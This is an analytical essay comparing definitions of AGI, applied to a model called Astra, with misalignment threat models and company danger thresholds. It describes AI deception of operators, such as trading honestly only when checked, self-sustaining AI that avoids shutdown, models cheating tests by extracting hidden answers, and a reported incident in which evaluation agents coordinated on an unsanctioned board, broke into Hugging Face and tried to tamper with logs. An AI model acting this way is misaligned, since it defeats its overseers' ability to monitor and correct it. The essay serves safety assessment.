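Estimating the time horizon of a model as strong as Astra is difficult for two reasons. First, METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using in May 2026, because too few of the tasks are long enough. Second, models can cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated those attempts. In November, METR researchers still described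 this kind of measurement as increasingly hard in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Easy questions reveal unreliability too. On Humanity's First Exam, even the best models averaged only 86% once they had to be consistent. That figure is for the leading models as a group and not for Astra in particular, but it suggests that Walsh's hat is safe. If a system gets each easy question right 97% of the time, which is about the best models' rate on a single try, the chance that it gets through 100 of them without a mistake is

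0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sceptic who asked 100 questions would therefore find at least one failure about 95% of the time. A supporter could fairly reply that most people would also get at least one wrong.

### Which system did the work

Five days after the release, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only prepared it for checking by computer, so it supports Brockman's claim less than it might seem to. The distinction in AGI Society applies here, because something several systems did together isn't necessarily something Astra can do.

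虎嗅 also credits Astra with solving ten open mathematical problems, but OpenAI said in August that an "internal version" had solved them. That version may have been Astra before its final training, or something else.

How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. A hospital deciding whether to buy Astra learns little from a proof by a model it can't use. But the internal model matters more than Astra to someone who wants to know whether AGI exists anywhere. OpenAI could have AGI for months before outsiders could check, and the public argument over Astra would be about the wrong system.

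Most of the definitions can apply to either Astra or the internal model, but each system has to be judged separately. Combining the internal model's skill at mathematics with Astra's skill at using a computer would describe a system that nobody has tested.

### Applying the definitions

For each definition, one open choice accounts for much of the disagreement between a supporter of Brockman's claim and a sceptic.

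| Definition | Choice | What a supporter could say | What a sceptic could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Combination rule | A majority of tasks is enough | It takes nearly all tasks, including everyday ones |
| Five stages | Tasks | Helping with a discovery makes a system an Innovator | An Innovator has to make the discovery itself |
| Charter | Tasks | Work done on a computer | All paid work |
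| AGI Score | Test setup | Notes that the product saves count as memory | Memory has to work without them |
| Cognitive profile | Pass mark | Above the median on every faculty | The 99th percentile, and then further scrutiny |

**Levels of AGI.** Astra is at least Emerging AGI, as were the chatbots of 2023. To be Competent, it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It surely does so in mathematics. The published scores don't show whether it does so in office work, because they don't include how skilled adults do on the same tasks. If "most" means more than half, Astra might well qualify. A sceptic could still deny it the level under the framework's own test, by naming several things that people typically do and Astra can't.

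**The five stages.** No stage is marked as AGI, so the scale can't confirm or refute Brockman's claim. It also can't firmly place Astra at a particular stage. The evidence for stage 4, Innovators, is better than one might expect, even without Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower the figure to 186. That is plainly aid in invention, though "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work Astra did.

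The evidence for stage 3, Agents, is thinner. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who had early access, said Astra could work on one job for several days, giving as his example a virtual Library of Alexandria that visitors can walk through. One satisfied user's account doesn't show how often Astra succeeds at such jobs. A published test of multi-day office projects would measure that.

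Stage 5, Organizations, looks further off. Huxiu (虎嗅) describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so its losses are better evidence of how hard the job is than of what Astra can do.

The public evidence suggests that Astra does not meet **the Charter's definition**. Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, which is relevant to a definition based on work, but Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also scored about 80 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on an Artificial Analysis test that weights tasks by their economic importance, according to TNW. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol would win about 61% of comparisons between them.

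The most direct evidence comes from tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is a single employer with unusually technical work, so this result can't show whether a model could do the job of a bookkeeper or translator. A GDPval score would help, but OpenAI reported none for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Even a perfect score wouldn't oblige a sceptic who counts all paid work to agree that Astra meets the definition.

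**The AGI Score.** Astra hasn't been graded, but it probably falls short of 100%. This would be the easiest verdict to establish, because losing one point is enough. A sceptic could skip the full grading and show only that Astra fails one of the tests of long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero.

The supporter's best reply is that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. If the notes count as part of the system, Astra might earn many of the ten points for storing memories. But it would still have to stop inventing facts. Its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, while the AGI Score allows made-up answers to fewer than 5% of questions. The tests differ, but the gap is large. If Astra earned nothing for storing memories or avoiding invented facts, and full marks for everything else,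 it would score 86%.

**The cognitive profile.** Nobody appears to have published a cognitive profile of Astra, so this definition gives no verdict. The nearest thing to a profile is the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, since ordinary people played the same games. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its software, so they would have reason to use the 99.9% result. But the games mainly involve learning, reasoning and planning, so the result is almost no evidence of whether Astra can follow one voice in a noisy room or notice that a guest wants to leave.

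The only evidence on metacognition is an anecdote. OpenAI asked both models to build a job-seeking website for someone changing careers. Sol worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Most people would probably have asked too, but assigning Astra a percentile would require giving many such tasks to many people.

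That would be affordable. ARC Prize paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session, plus small bonuses. At that rate, basic pay for 500 people to do one session for each of the ten faculties would be $575,000. Designing good private tasks would cost more, but a company that wanted to show its model had reached the human level could easily pay an independent group for both.

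## How well the levels match the abilities that misalignment threats require

If OpenAI paid for a cognitive profile of Astra and everyone accepted the result, people would know how Astra compared with a sample of adults, but not whether it could deceive its operators or keep itself running after they tried to shut it down. Answering those questions takes a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Each threat model has prerequisites, which are the abilities or conditions the harm requires. An AGI level gives good warning of a threat only if systems reach the level before they have all of that threat's prerequisites, and not so long before that people stop paying attention.

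### Four threat models

**Deception.** Suppose a bank trains an AI system to make profitable trades, but the system learns to aim for high recorded profits, which it can also get by hiding losses. Its developers will retrain it if they notice, but it can keep its goal by trading honestly whenever they check. To do this, it has to plan, recognise when it is being tested, and predict what the developers will notice.

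Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, analyses a broader version of this threat, in which misaligned systems seek power over people. He focuses on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or scientific research. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system got more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but it models only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means a system knowing that it is an AI system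 and whether it is still in training.

Carlsmith doesn't think the threat requires AGI, because a system could have all three properties and be useless at most other things. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the danger. His original estimates also show how much depends on other conditions. He put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of a catastrophe from them at about 5%, so the chance of catastrophe if they became possible and affordable was about one in thirteen. He later raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

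**Automated AI research.** A system that could do AI research on its own might speed up progress so much that other dangers arrived with little warning. A misaligned one could also shape its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Such manipulation requires skill at research and programming, access to the company's computers, and enough skill at deception to get past reviewers.

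Hendrycks and colleagues define self-sustaining AI as an AI that can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. It needs to earn more than it costs to run, but it doesn't need to be good at most jobs. Suppose a program rents computers for $2,000 a month and earns $2,500 a month selling stock photographs. Every four months, it saves enough to pay for another copy's first month. If each copy does the same, there are 64 copies after two years. This assumes steady demand and no account closures, but a real system would have to find new customers and avoid being shut down.

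**Gradual disempowerment.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat that requires no plotting and no sudden jump in ability. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because those systems depend on people's work. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, much of it out of wages, makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and then the influence they had by spending and striking. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People might stay comfortable for a long time meanwhile, because the economy could be growing fast.

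| Threat model | Abilities it requires | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Planning, awareness of its situation, predicting people | Operators who rely on the system and can't check everything |
| Automated AI research | Research and programming, plus subterfuge if the system is misaligned | Access to computing power and to the training of later models |
| Self-sustaining AI | Earning money, renting computers, avoiding shutdown | Customers, and companies willing to rent it computers |
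| Gradual disempowerment | Doing a large share of work at a lower cost than people | Widespread adoption |

Gradual disempowerment fits the usual meaning of misalignment least well, because it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when AI could do a third of all work, employers would still need people for the rest, and people would keep much of their bargaining power.

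### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues connect their levels only loosely to risks. They expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption and job losses, and they think concerns about extreme risks are most likely to arise at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. They suggest that a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. Below the Expert level, they expect risks to come mostly from what people do with AI.

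"Levels of AGI" treats capability as necessary but not sufficient for misalignment risks, and adds a separate scale for how much a system does without people.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Systems likely to make it practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates parts of it | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
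| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | People treat AI as human |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

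Separating the scales makes sense because a hospital could use an Exceptional AGI only to answer doctors' questions, and a reckless company could let a mediocre system run its payroll unsupervised. But the second example also shows a gap in the table, because people can grant a system full autonomy before it is good enough for it. Morris and colleagues also write that a fully autonomous system, as they define it, can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight. If so, a misaligned system left to run by itself wouldn't strictly count as autonomy level 5, although misalignment is one of the risks listed for that level.

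Shah and colleagues chose Exceptional AGI as the subject of Google DeepMind's safety plan, but only "for illustrative purposes". They write that different capabilities enable different severe harms, so nobody can identify a single level at which all the risks emerge. Their plan addresses misuse and misalignment but not structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, so it leaves out most of gradual disempowerment.

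Hendrycks and colleagues separate the dangers from AGI even more clearly. They list self-sustaining AI and AI that does all AI research by itself among the systems that could arrive before or after AGI, so a high AGI Score was never meant to show that either was close.

### Matching the definitions to the threats

**Levels of AGI** bases a system's level on what it can do at "most" tasks, so a system could be better than 99% of skilled adults at hacking, persuasion and AI research and still be only Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might be dangerous if it learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, and they lean towards including dangerous abilities in an AGI benchmark. But if the result were a single level, three dangerous tasks in a list of 100 would rarely change it. The full list of results, which they want developers to publish, would give a much better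 warning.

Of OpenAI's five stages, Innovators is the closest to automated AI research, but OpenAI's wording doesn't distinguish inventing better ways to train AI from other kinds of invention. Agents covers some of the planning that deception requires. Organizations is relevant to gradual disempowerment, since companies could replace whole departments with systems that reached that stage. OpenAI doesn't mention deceiving people or avoiding shutdown in any of the stages.

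A system can be dangerous long before it meets the Charter's threshold of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. In a country with 100 million workers, of whom 50,000 do AI research, a system that replaced every AI researcher would have replaced only 0.05% of workers. A system needs an even smaller share of the economy to sustain itself. Claude Fable 5 completed about one in six freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, far short of "most", but a system that knew in advance which projects it could do might cover its costs with those alone.

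Profit is also a late sign of ability. A company can use a powerful model for its own research for months without selling it, and a system's secret preparations to deceive its operators generate no profit. Gradual disempowerment is different because its harm comes from widespread use, which economic measures can track well. For this threat, the share of national income that goes to workers would be a better warning than the profits of AI companies. Suppose 100 accountants, who together earn $5 million a year, lose their jobs to software that costs their employers $50,000 a year. The developer's annual profit rises by at most $50,000, while workers lose $5 million a year in wages.

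The AGI Score's equal weights can make a dangerous system look less advanced than a harmless one. A system that can't process sound, and does no better than GPT-5 on speed, would score at most 83% even if it were an excellent planner and manipulator. Hearing might matter for a telephone scam, but such a system could still deceive its developers in writing. A system that couldn't plan or predict what other people think, but earned every other point, would score more than 94%, because those two abilities share six points with two others under on-the-spot reasoning.

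The cognitive profile is the closest match to the abilities that deception requires. It has separate results for executive functions (which include planning), social cognition and metacognition. Metacognition is related to situational awareness, though a system could judge its own memory accurately and still not realise that it was being tested. Anyone using the profile as a warning would need to look at those three results and ignore the overall pattern, because a system with superb planning and poor hearing counts as having "significant cognitive weaknesses".

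The profile can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Its comparison group is adults in general, while the threat Carlsmith describes requires a system to outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking. In a sample of 1,000 adults, hardly anyone can break into a company's network, so a system could reach the 99th percentile at hacking and still be far less capable than a professional.

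All of these definitions also measure what a system can do but not how many copies of it are running, although ten thousand copies of a competent programmer pose a very different threat from one. Shah and colleagues note that automating ordinary human abilities, then running them at much greater speed and scale, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish.

| Definition | Threat it matches best | How it can mislead |
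|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Gradual disempowerment, at the Expert level | A few dangerous strengths don't raise the level |
| Five stages | Automated AI research, at the Innovators stage | The wording covers any invention |
| Charter | Gradual disempowerment, if measured by work AI has taken over | Deception needs no share of the economy |
| AGI Score | None closely | Hearing counts for more than planning |
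| Cognitive profile | Deception | Weaknesses that don't matter for the threat decide the overall pattern |

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Two nurses can be equally able to steal from the medicine cupboard and falsify its records, even if only one of them does. None of the definitions of AGI measures propensity. Burnell and colleagues list a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values as propensities that people need to evaluate, but they leave a full account of propensities outside the scope of their paper.

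Leaving propensity out of a definition of intelligence is reasonable, but it limits what a level can show about safety. A high level can't establish that a system is dangerous, since the system might be reliably well behaved. But a low enough result on the right abilities can establish that a system is safe in one respect, because its propensities don't matter if it couldn't cause severe harm even by trying. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument. In April 2025 they thought it still worked for the models of the time but might soon stop applying.

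Once it stops applying, testers have to measure propensity directly, and this is harder. A system that lacks an ability usually can't fake having it, but a system with bad intentions can behave well during a test. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Rare behaviour is another difficulty. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a serious rule, the chance that at least one does so is

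1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

A tester who watched 100 such agents would most likely see nothing wrong. If agents can communicate, one can also pass its methods to the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. They spent several days trying to cheat the evaluation, and their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs.

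The incident is strong evidence against waiting for an agreed AGI level before taking misalignment seriously. Huang had already said that AGI existed, but Brockman made his claim only two months after the incident, and many researchers rejected both. The break-in required skill at hacking, persistence and coordination, but it didn't require the agents to match a typical adult at everything else. The agents also acted on aims that OpenAI hadn't intended, which fits badly with the expectation of Morris and colleagues that risks below Expert AGI would come mostly from people. Someone could defend that expectation by arguing that the agents were already Expert AGI, and nobody could disprove this without a benchmark.

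The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were taking a hacking test, where breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, and they were trying to cheat on the test rather than gain lasting power. Carlsmith treats the difference between those aims as crucial, because people can usually stop and correct a system that isn't trying to hold on to power. The incident doesn't show that these agents would have resisted a determined effort to shut them down, or had a goal that lasted beyond the evaluation.

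The investigation was also short. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That seems right, because the attack showed harmful conduct that people had mostly discussed as a future possibility, and the world could absorb the damage.

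### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies already have an alternative to AGI levels in danger thresholds, which are capability levels in their safety policies that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies usually write each threshold for a particular threat. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, includes two thresholds that concern misalignment.

One is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raised the odds of a later catastrophe. These criteria match the deception threat better than any AGI level does because they include access and reliance,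 which a test of the model alone can't measure, and require only moderate ability.

Anthropic would reach the other threshold, for automated research, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

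Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times more efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18. Doubling how much each researcher gets done wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because extra work often brings diminishing returns.

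### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI's boost to the company's research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

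METR then did its own assessment, without payment from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous 18 months, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

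| METR's analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9 on the main estimate. The policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If AI had to double the rate by itself, the threshold wouldn't be met on that estimate.

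Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The reason is understandable, since publishing how to speed up AI research would worsen the danger the threshold is meant to manage. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access wouldn't have ended the disagreement.

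People who read the same policy reached different verdicts within days on whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the company had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

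### Better aimed or more decidable

The research threshold fixes more than most definitions of AGI, and it avoids some of their hardest choices.

| Choice | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Progress in AI's overall capabilities | The index used to measure it |
| Comparison group | Earlier progress without significant help from AI, or Anthropic's own researchers | When AI's help became significant |
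| Pass mark | Double the rate, or replacing every researcher at up to about five times the cost | How certain the estimate must be |
| Combination rule | Either route is enough | How the index weights different abilities |
| Test setup | AI as Anthropic uses it in its own research | Which future models count towards an expectation |
| Judge | Anthropic, with an outside review | Who prevails if they disagree |

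Comparing a company's progress with its past progress removes the need to decide what a typical human can do. It also narrows the dispute from what is being measured, which people arguing about AGI often disagree on, to how to describe the result. METR and Anthropic differed over whether to describe a figure just below two as roughly two or as less than two.

But the word "expect" makes it harder to determine whether the threshold has been reached, because it requires a forecast, as "ability to generate" did in OpenAI's profit test. Anthropic probably had little choice, since a threshold that counted only observed progress would be easier to check but might trigger after the danger had arrived.

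Anthropic could more easily fix the problem caused by uncertainty in the estimate. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so the true speed-up could be above or below the threshold. If the policy stated that the threshold is met once the top of the interval reaches two, METR's result would have met it, though this rule would produce more false alarms. If the bottom had to reach two, the same result would have fallen short. Either rule would make the threshold more decidable than choosing a rule after seeing the result.

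The threshold for misaligned AI is much less exact. "Highly relied on", "moderate capacity" and "plausible" aren't defined numerically, and two careful people could easily disagree about all of them, whereas graders can settle most of the AGI Score one task at a time. A threshold written for one danger therefore fits that danger better than an AGI level does, but it isn't always easier to tell whether a system has reached it. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a system has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

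Outside reviewers partly make up for this, because they can at least identify where an argument fails. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, the company drew on a survey about model use whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. A review this specific gives the company something to correct, unlike a general complaint that "it isn't really AGI".

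How much protection a threshold provides also depends on what the company does after crossing it. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to halt training when a model reached certain thresholds, unless it could be confident of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, partly because it didn't want to stop alone while competitors continued. Its plan for the research threshold now includes better security, full records of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' propensities and published reports with outside review. Milder consequences give a company less reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold, but they also reduce the protection that an accurate verdict provides.

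### AGI levels as a broad warning

Danger thresholds cover only the threats that somebody has thought of. A developer might have good thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and AI research but none for skill at winning the trust of lonely people and asking them for favours. Carlsmith notes that the tasks that bring real power can change as society and technology change, so a list written in 2026 may miss an ability that matters in 2028. A system that improves at almost everything will probably improve at some dangerous things that aren't on the list, so a rising AGI level is a good reason to look for them.

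Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, the arrival of AGI calls for precautions whether or not it is aligned. They take AGI to be a generally intelligent agent, possibly a robot, so their argument applies most clearly to systems that act in the world. It applies less clearly to a model that only answers questions, even one that scores 100% on a set of cognitive tests.

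A broad warning is also easier for the public and legislators to follow than a dozen technical thresholds. It works best when the level and the rule for reaching it are lenient. For example, a government could order a wide review of AI risks as soon as a system reached Competent AGI under the majority rule, even if sceptics preferred a rule of 95%. The worst result of a false alarm would be an unnecessary review. Waiting for Exceptional AGI would be riskier, because a system with uneven abilities could have all the prerequisites for deception or automated research well before then.

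Waiting could also leave very little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this simple extrapolation naive. Even if it takes several years, starting a review at a lower level gives reviewers more time to find the dangers that nobody has written a threshold for.

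There is no such support for the opposite inference, that a system below some AGI level must be safe. The Hugging Face agents would have caused the same damage even if they could not hear, follow a film or draw.
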